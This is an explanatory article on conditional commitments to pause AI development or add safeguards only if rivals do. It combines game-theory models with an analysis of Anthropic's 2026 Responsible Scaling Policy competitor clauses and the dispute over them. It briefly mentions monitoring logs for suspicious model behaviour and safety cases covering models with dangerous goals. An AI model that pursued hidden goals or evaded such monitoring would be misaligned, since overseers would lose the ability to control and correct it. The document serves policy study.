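# Conditional commitments to pause AI development or add safeguards only if rivals do too

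## How a promise tied to rivals' conduct works

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a conditional commitment is a promise to take on a burden for the sake of safety if named others take on a matching one. The burden may be a pause, which halts a defined part of AI development for a time, such as the training of very large models. It may be pacing, which slows the improvement of AI without halting it. Or it may be extra safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, protection of the model's files against theft, and monitoring. The promises that matter most come from frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models of the day or models close to them, and from the states in which they work.

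A developer that pauses alone gives up revenue and research progress, while any reduction in risk benefits everyone, rivals included. Risk may not fall at all, since a less careful rival can use the time to take the lead. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, counted this among the main limits of voluntary safety promises, since responsible developers might keep them while irresponsible ones rush forward. Karnofsky added that the same difficulty affects most ways of reducing AI risk.

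How much a country gives up by pausing alone depends on the size of its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses, that flow fades as the follower catches up, so the follower needs 12 months rather than six to draw level. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause. The leader would lose its lead by pausing alone for longer, but a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of real risks. They also assume that the first country to reach the end of the dangerous period removes the danger for both. If the follower instead runs its own programme to the end,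 the 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

### Two kinds of "if"

Some safety promises depend on what the developer's own model can do, and others on what rivals do. Both kinds are conditional, and readers have often confused the two.

Karnofsky's if-then commitments belong with the promises about a developer's own model. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. The level of ability that triggers this duty is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky called a tripwire. In the primer's main example, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious actor advice good enough to create a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of that person producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky pictured someone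 with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model crosses the tripwire may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those terms should neither release nor keep the model. In practice, it would have to stop earlier, when tests show that the model is nearing the tripwire.

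Companies took up the idea quickly. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this type. Karnofsky later explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one aim had been to make developers prepare safeguards urgently. Some embarrassment at falling short of a published standard was enough for that, so the promises did not have to be ironclad.

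An if-then commitment does not by itself address the lone pauser's problem, because a developer whose model crosses the threshold must add the safeguards whatever its rivals are doing. Regulation that binds every developer would solve this, and Karnofsky wrote in a discussion of the 2026 essay that government action had been the goal of the earlier writing on if-then commitments. For the period before regulation, the 2024 primer suggested an escape clause that lets a developer stop keeping its commitments if someone who does not keep them is close to building more capable models. Under this clause, rivals' conduct can release a developer from a promise that already binds it, whereas a conditional commitment of the type defined above does not bind a developer until its rivals meet the condition.

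A developer can start with strong safeguards and relax them if rivals do not match them, or start with weaker ones and strengthen them if rivals do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched from the first design to the second in February 2026. The two designs can lead to the same safeguards when everyone knows what rivals are doing, but they lead to different ones when nobody knows or nobody acts. In those cases, a developer that starts with strong safeguards keeps them until it decides to relax them, while one that starts with weaker safeguards does not strengthen them until it is satisfied that rivals have strengthened theirs.

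### The five parts of a conditional commitment

Five parts are enough to describe any conditional commitment. The table sets them out with an invented promise by one company.

| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that brings the promise into play | One of the company's models can do most of the work of designing its successor |
| Matching condition | What rivals must do before the promise binds | Two named rivals stop all training runs above a stated size |
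| Promised act | What the company then does | It stops its own runs above that size for six months |
| Evidence | Who checks, and by what means | Outside inspectors examine the computing records of all three |
| Exit | When the company may stop | The inspectors report a breach, or the six months end |

The invented promise contains both kinds of "if", with a capability threshold as its trigger and the rivals' conduct as its matching condition. Many real promises lack one or more of the parts. Karnofsky's sample escape clause, for example, has an exit but no provision for evidence. It does not specify who decides that a rival is "close", so that decision falls to the company that would profit from leaving. A promise to slow down "if others do" has only a partial matching condition, because it does not specify which others must slow down or by how much.

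### A two-developer example

A numerical example shows why the matching condition matters. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for a developer overall, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 for each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 for each |

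Without promises, both continue. If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better for A in either case, and the same holds for B, so each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose A promises to pause only if B does, and B believes it. If B pauses, A pauses too, and B gets 3. If B continues, so does A, and B gets 1. Pausing is now B's best reply. The promise works by removing the two outcomes in which the developers act differently, so B can no longer get 4 and A no longer risks getting 0. If B continues anyway, A gets 1, the same as it would have got without the promise. An unconditional promise by A to pause would have the opposite effect, because B could then continue and get 4.

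Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if one state credibly commits to cooperate on condition that the other does, the other has sufficient reason to commit too. Shops use a similar device when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) note in *A commitment folk theorem* that this removes the competitor's reason to undercut them. If all sellers do this, each does best by charging the monopoly price.

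The argument so far assumes that A can see what B does before A is exposed and that A will keep its promise, but developers and states can't count on either.

### Secret breaches

Suppose that both developers have agreed to pause and that B continues in secret. With chance *d*, A discovers this in time, resumes its own work, and both end with 1. With chance 1 − *d*, A discovers it too late or never, and B gets 4. The expected payoff from cheating is

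4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*.

B gets 3 by keeping the agreement and an average of 4 − 3*d* by cheating, where *d* is the chance that A catches it. Cheating is therefore the worse choice when *d* exceeds 1/3. This threshold is what B gains by cheating undetected (4 instead of 3) divided by what it loses if A catches it (1 instead of 4).

A one-in-three chance of detection is a low requirement, and the result does not depend on these particular numbers. Gan solved a more complex game with the same order of payoffs: 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered, 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. Cheating gains 0.7 over a joint pause if it goes unanswered, and getting caught lowers that payoff by 2.2, so the chance of detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At the start of the pause, the follower needs a year to catch up and may be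 caught at any point during it, so a monitoring system that would take 31 months on average to detect a breach is good enough.

Deterrence at this level gives little protection. It works only on a rival that weighs the odds as the example does. If a rival cheats anyway, through misjudgement or because it values the lead more highly, it succeeds about two times in three.

Catching a breach in time also gets harder as the pause goes on. In Gan's model the stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a programme that restarts in secret advances faster the later it begins. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. If monitoring stayed at its initial intensity, the chance of catching a breach in time would fall from 32% to about 24% and then 17%. The parties can restore it by paying for more monitoring, until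 monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. With Gan's chosen costs, that happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. If it costs half as much, cooperation holds at least through month 31.8 of the planned 36. After that, a secret programme no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart, and the model of a breach no longer applies.

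Detection deters defection only if a response follows. In the two-developer example, A would respond because resuming gives it 1 and waiting gives it 0. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race between two blocs and centers on this response. Once one side detects a defection, it can abandon the agreement immediately, so the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest advantage before the other side leaves.

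### The honest side's risk

The same agreement looks different to a developer that intends to keep its word and doubts the other. Let A believe that B will cheat with chance *q*. If B is honest, A gets 3. If B cheats, A gets 1 when it finds out in time and 0 when it does not, which comes to *d* on average. Joining is therefore worth

3(1 − *q*) + *qd* = 3 − *q*(3 − *d*),

and staying out is worth 1. Joining is better as long as *q* is below 2/(3 − *d*). Even with no detection at all the limit is 2/3, so A should join although it thinks B more likely to cheat than not.

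That tolerance comes from the mild penalty for being left behind, a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Many who oppose a pause expect a far worse outcome, such as lasting subordination to a hostile power. If the lone pauser gets −6 instead of 0, the limit becomes 2/(9 − 7*d*).

| Chance of catching a breach in time (*d*) | Highest tolerable *q* if being left behind is worth 0 | Highest tolerable *q* if it is worth −6 |
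|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Reassuring a partner can therefore require much more detection than deterring a rival. At *d* = 1/3, a calculating rival is already indifferent between cheating and complying, but a fearful partner joins only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 30%. Two people who agree on every fact about monitoring can still disagree about a pause because one has −6 in mind and the other 0.

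Katzke and Futerman argue that checking could be far from perfect and still support an agreement between the United States and China. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is greater than one in nine. This low figure again depends on the value given to holding back alone, which is only 1 worse than a race. Yet Katzke and Futerman say that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 58% confident that the other would hold back. Certainty would still be unnecessary, as they conclude, but the example would not support the claim that checking could be "far from perfect".

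### False alarms

Evidence can also suggest a breach where none took place. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, and that any such conclusion ends the pause. A pause between two honest developers would then have a 54% chance (0.95^12) of lasting a year and a 29% chance of lasting two. For a 90% chance of lasting the first year, the monthly rate of false alarms would have to be below 0.9%.

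False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that expects the pause to collapse anyway has less to lose by cheating. If the year is treated as a single round in which a false alarm leaves both sides with 1, a 46% chance of that outcome lowers the average value of the joint pause from 3 to about 2.1. The chance of catching a real breach must then exceed 64% to deter cheating, almost double the earlier figure.

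Countries can reduce false alarms by confirming each alarm before acting on it. If a second, independent check must agree with the first, the monthly rate of false alarms drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the pause has a 97% chance of lasting the year. But both checks must then also detect a real breach. If each has a 0.6 chance of catching one, the chance that both do is 0.36, which is barely enough to deter. Confirmation also takes time. Gan assumes that findings are always true, so the model has no false alarms, but it does show how delay shortens cooperation. If a country needs one month to restart after a finding, the last date at which cooperation holds moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two, that date moves to month 10.9.

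The wording of the exit clause matters as much as the quality of the evidence about rivals' conduct. If a developer needs proof that a rival has cheated before it can resume work, the pause is less likely to collapse than if suspicion is enough, but the developer is exposed to cheating for longer.

### Who goes first

Two developers can each sincerely promise to pause and still never do so. If A says "I will pause once you have paused" and B says the same, each waits for the other, and both go on developing without breaking their promises.

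Kalai and colleagues analyze the problem in general form. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to match the other's action, two outcomes are consistent with their commitments: both cooperate, or both defect. The commitments don't determine which outcome occurs, and developers who are already racing start from mutual defection. Other combinations of commitments cannot be kept together. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true.

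In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling worked out which promises two sides need to start cooperating. When both sides in such a game must choose at the same moment, both must promise, because a promise from only one leaves the other free to exploit it. When they choose in turn, the second mover must be able to make a promise that depends on what the first does. If only one side can make believable promises, the two can agree that the other goes first. For AI, this suggests that the developer or state with the better record of keeping its word should promise to follow, and the less trusted one should act first. Such promises are hard to enforce, because this takes an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. Between rival states, the only sure punishment is one the injured party can carry out itself, by denouncing the agreement.

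Another solution is to make each promise depend on the other side's promise rather than its action. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) described his result as giving a rigorous meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". Each player submits a computer program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other's text. If both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect", the texts match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the original program defects. The player who deviated then gets at most the payoff of mutual defection, which in the example above is 1, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, so neither player gains by changing its program. Nobody has to go first, because the programs compare texts before anyone acts.

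Kalai and colleagues extended the approach from programs to commitments in general. Their rule is that a commitment must respond to the commitment the other side has chosen, not to the action that results from it. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce may hire a flexible or a tough lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. The tough lawyer is always aggressive, while the flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring the flexible lawyer is therefore never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. A contract works the same way, because it binds each party only if the other has also signed.

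An AI developer's version would be "we will pause on 1 March if, by then, you have signed this same text". Signing carries little risk, since a developer that signs alone doesn't have to pause, and the shared date means neither has to stop first. Large groups can use the same idea in pledges that take effect only after a set number of people have signed.

The two mathematical results are broader than these examples. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least what that player could secure against a hostile opponent, which is 1 in the example. Tennenholtz proved that suitable programs can sustain any individually rational outcome that the players can reach by choosing independently. Kalai and colleagues proved for two-player games that a single set of voluntary commitments can also sustain individually rational outcomes that require the players to coordinate by drawing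 lots. The term "folk theorem" in their title comes from a similar result about games played many times. The outcomes that commitments can sustain include an even-handed pause, a pause on terms that favour one side, and no pause at all. The theorems therefore show that rivals can reach a good agreement without a common authority, but not which agreement they will choose. Kalai and colleagues expect the parties to settle that through ordinary talk.

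Company promises also don't fully meet the theorems' assumptions. A program runs as written, and the other player can read all of it. Rivals can read a company's policy too, but the company can rewrite it next month, and the text does not show how managers will interpret it. Tennenholtz's test also requires an exact match, so two developers whose policies have the same effect in different words would fail it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considered that equilibrium fragile for this sort of reason and proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. The small chance of unconditional cooperation keeps two such programs from waiting for each other forever.

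Schelling suggested a remedy that needs no source code. Parties that do not trust each other can divide one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that each step puts little at risk and cheating on any of them forfeits the rest. If the loss from pausing alone grows in proportion to time, a developer that goes first in a series of twelve one-month pauses risks a twelfth of what it would risk with a full year. The method suits pacing and safeguards that developers can add one by one, but it works poorly when a single month's advantage could decide the race.

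### What the example leaves out

The example treats the advantage of continuing alone as pure gain, but a developer that races may cause an accident that hurts it as much as anyone. If a catastrophe would harm both sides equally, each side's payoff falls by the expected harm in every outcome where at least one side continues. The payoff for a joint pause stays at 3. The other payoffs, and the kind of game the two sides are playing, depend on how large the expected harm is when one side continues and when both do.

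| Expected accident cost to each side: one continues / both continue | Lone continuer | Lone pauser | Both continue | Each side's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Continue, whatever the other does |
| 1.5 / 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Do what the other does |
| 1.5 / 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −2 | Pause, whatever the other does |
| 0.5 / 2 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Do the opposite of the other |

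With costs of 1.5 and 2, a developer that trusts its rival to pause no longer has a reason to cheat. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They argue that it describes a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a technology able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. A conditional commitment is easier to make work in such a game because it has to reassure the rival but hardly has to deter it. With costs of 1.5 and 3, a developer should pause even if its rival does not, so requiring the rival to pause too would only delay a step already in the developer's interest.

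With costs of 0.5 and 2, each side would like to continue alone but would rather accept a rival's lead than join a race that endangers everyone. The threat in "I pause only if you do" is then not credible, because a developer that discovers a breach does better to keep pausing. Gan found the same effect in a version of the model that uses the scenario's own risk figures, which are very high. At first the leader would not respond to a breach, so even perfect monitoring could not deter one. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause have made a race less deadly, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

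Fear of an accident can therefore help or hinder a conditional commitment, depending on what people believe about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of two states that either race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. The paper varies the cost of losing control, the advantage to the winner, the gap in capability between the states, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and it finds four possible situations. Both states pause out of self-interest, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The last situation cannot occur in the symmetrical example above.

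The size of the gap between rivals also affects how hard an agreement is to keep. Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race strongest between near equals. Gan reaches the same conclusion through different reasoning. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A promise that would hold between a clear leader and a distant second may therefore fail between two companies that release comparable models weeks apart.

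The example also assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, including how much the other side values winning. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* points out that research on conditional commitments had largely neglected private information, and it adds commitments under which a party reveals what it knows only if the other does too. Besides costing money, inspections may expose secrets that matter for security.

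Frontier AI has more than two developers. Suppose a company faces five rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of cheating. The chance that at least one cheats is 41%. A company that assigns a value of −6 to being left behind could tolerate only a 22% chance if it had no way to detect cheating, so it should join only if the chance of catching a breach in time is at least 59%.

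## Anthropic's commitments related to competitors

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic added conditional commitments to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the same revision, it dropped an older promise to keep its safeguards adequate or pause, regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, was still current in mid-November.

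### The promise before 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level of safeguards. ASL-3, which Anthropic activated for the relevant models in May 2025, includes software filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and controls against theft of the model's files. When it announced the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time (quoted in an early forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*). In the summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially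 catastrophic models without measures that keep risk acceptable.

A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. Williams and Freund, who analysed the revision for the research organisation GovAI, describe how this exception widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop it. From the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle.

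### Why Anthropic changed the policy

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it assessed whether the old version had achieved what the company hoped. It concluded that the policy had pushed the company to build better filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act, but this mostly had not happened.

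One reason was that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

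The higher safety levels also included requirements that a single company may be unable to meet. Anthropic pointed to a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND's strictest security standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattack, and the report described meeting it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

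The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is about collective action: society should care about the total risk from all developers, and each contributes only part of it. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others went on without strong ones, the world could become more dangerous. The least careful companies would then set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research or serve the public good. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

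This argument rests on two claims. The first is that a pause by one developer does little to slow the others. Whether this is true depends on the size of the leader's lead and on how much rivals learn from the leader. In Gan's model, a one-year pause by the leader alone worked almost as well as a joint one. The second claim is that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. A rival can believe the same of itself, and if every developer does, then by this argument they should all continue.

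Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or a pause. The public could therefore have got a misleading picture of the risk.

### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included two lists of safeguards for each capability threshold. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

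The columns are similar at the lower thresholds. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It expects these protections to meet the industry-wide standard.

They differ most at the threshold for automated research and development (R&D), where AI does or greatly speeds up the work of large research teams. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its models' tendencies systematically. It also aims to be better than outside bug-bounty participants at finding ways around its own filters, and to publish its findings in regular Risk Reports.

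The industry-wide recommendation is far more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights would not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the model has dangerous goals. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly RAND's SL4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

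Even this standard depends partly on what rivals do. A developer must defend its weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, but members of the regime don't have to treat each other as threats. Each developer that joins could therefore make security easier for the others.

### What counts as "highly capable"

Two of the three commitments related to competitors, including both that promise delay, apply only to "highly capable" models. Section 3.6 of the policy gives a model this status if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-R&D threshold for AI research. It can do so in either of two ways:

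- **Substitution.** Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with AI automating the research.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is roughly an 81-fold improvement in a single year. The rate must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also seem likely that progress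 would accelerate further if the trend continued.

Anthropic has moved this threshold several times. Until February 2026 the policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold and kept only the higher one.

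In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic explained that the threshold meant double the progress in capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Under version 3.4, the threshold would also not be met if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. It wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

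These definitions determine when the promises of delay can apply. A model could seriously help people make biological weapons without being "highly capable" in this sense, and neither promise would cover it.

### The three scenarios

Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", pairs three scenarios with three promises.

**Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it promises to require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of the industry-wide recommendations, and to delay development and deployment as needed. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, even if the argument is unfinished. The delay can therefore last only as long as the lead does. That could still be a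 substantial period, since in Gan's model the follower also slows down once the leader stops. The commitment applies whether or not rivals restrain themselves, provided they are far behind.

**Competitors have strong safety measures.** This scenario applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has developed a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic then promises to meet or exceed these competitors' overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can assess it, and to delay its own highly capable models until it does.

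This commitment best fits the pattern of matching a rival's burden, and it requires the rivals to act first. If another developer copied the clause word for word, the two could be left waiting for each other to act.

Anthropic's **general upleveling** commitment applies when it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces a priority risk significantly better than its own, and it could adopt that safeguard at comparable or lower cost or effort. Anthropic then promises a significant effort to match that standard, but it "will not necessarily delay" its models to do so. The promise can apply at any time, because it requires only one better-protected rival and neither company needs to have a highly capable model. Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a race to the top and urge other companies to copy it. However, it does not require Anthropic to match a safeguard that would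 cost it much more than it cost the rival.

Anthropic itself judges whether a scenario applies. It calls the commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects that it will often lack the information to be sure and have to use its best judgement. The policy does not name the competitors that count, define "soon", or give an outside body the power to decide that a scenario has begun.

### Which situations the promises cover

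The table assumes that Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one. The columns describe safeguards at rivals that have such a model or may soon have one. "Strong" means that Anthropic has strong evidence of good safeguards at all of these rivals. "Weak" means that at least one is known to have poor safeguards. "Unclear" means that Anthropic cannot assess at least one and knows of none with poor safeguards. When Anthropic has a clear lead, there are no such rivals, so the columns make no difference.

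| Anthropic's lead | Rivals' safety: strong | Rivals' safety: weak | Rivals' safety: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Delay until the safety argument is ready or the lead is gone | Same | Same |
| Absent | Delay until Anthropic matches its rivals | No duty to delay | No duty to delay |
| Unclear | Delay until Anthropic matches its rivals, if the evidence covers every rival that may be close | No duty to delay | No duty to delay |

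Suppose three rivals are close behind Anthropic. Two have excellent safeguards that outsiders can inspect, and the third publishes almost nothing. Anthropic has no clear lead and lacks strong evidence about the third company's safeguards, so it has no duty to delay, even to match the two careful companies. At most, it must make a significant effort to adopt those of their safeguards that are easier to implement. The requirement for strong evidence about every close competitor is also harder to meet when there are more of them. If each of three rivals has an independent 80% chance of proving its safeguards strong, the chance that all three do is only 51%.

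Anthropic must also work out which rivals are close to a highly capable model. For the acceleration test, it would have to know how fast another company's models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI doing the research. Anthropic has found this hard to establish even for its own models, with full access to its own records.

Anthropic still has some duties where the table shows no duty to delay. If it judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk but goes ahead, partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic's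 *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its share sale, describes the trust as a body of financially disinterested trustees that generally elects a majority of the directors. This public justification, along with any required approvals, replaces the pause that the old policy called for at this point.

Appendix A also says that, even in cases the scenarios do not cover, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Readers of version 3.0 had found the language on this point unclear, and in version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that it was, and always had been, free to pause whenever it saw fit. The appendix is therefore not a complete list of occasions for a pause. The commitment to consider pausing is weak because it has no trigger, Anthropic could meet it by considering a pause and deciding against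 one, and no one outside the company could tell whether it had done so.

### Was the old promise unconditional?

The February revision set off a long dispute on the forum LessWrong. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression.

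One critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported hearing exactly that from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times. The critic said the employees contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, and told outsiders to hold the company to the policy. Another commenter had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the commitment to pause, which some people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky replied that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. Karnofsky was also surprised that critics had given so few specifics about who had promised what, but guessed that there was some truth in the complaints.

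The participants also disagreed about whether a company can commit itself through a document that it is free to rewrite. The critic who had spoken to employees argued that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still thought a pause was a good idea, since otherwise they would change the text. A participant who had earlier defended the policy as clear about when Anthropic would pause replied that they had meant the text as it stood. This participant added that the plan had always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, and that version 3.0 relied on transparency instead because such regulation had become extremely unlikely.

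Under the 2023 footnote, an ordinary careless competitor did not release Anthropic from its promise, so people had good reason to read that version as close to unconditional. After October 2024, such a competitor could release Anthropic, so the later change was smaller than the reaction suggests. But Anthropic kept this exception in a footnote, while the 2025 summary referred to a public commitment.

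Anthropic can also revise Appendix A. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but need not give earlier notice. A rival could therefore add costly safeguards because it expects Anthropic to match them, and Anthropic could then change its promise without warning.

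### Other arguments for and against the change

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the revision and came to a more positive one. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn heavy public scrutiny. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies release would not have the same effect. They were less worried than they might have been because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the footnote had always made the promise conditional.

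They compare three courses open to Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and later fallen behind. It could have left the promise in place and used the footnote to escape it, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, give its reasons and add other measures. They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover models Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells.

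Another option was for Anthropic to keep strong safeguards as the default, move the exception that allowed it to relax them into the main text, and state what evidence about rivals the exception required. Anthropic would still have had an incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed, but it would have had to show that a rival was careless before relaxing its safeguards.

Williams and Freund also find the new unilateral promises too modest. They say Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They argue that if solving the problem requires collective action, the company should push harder for regulation. They fear that other companies will cite the revision to justify weakening their own promises without publishing more in return.

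Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, raises a different objection. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf argues that Anthropic's policy had from the start focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. On that view, restoring the promise to pause would not fix the policy's main flaw.

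### The threshold statements of November 2026

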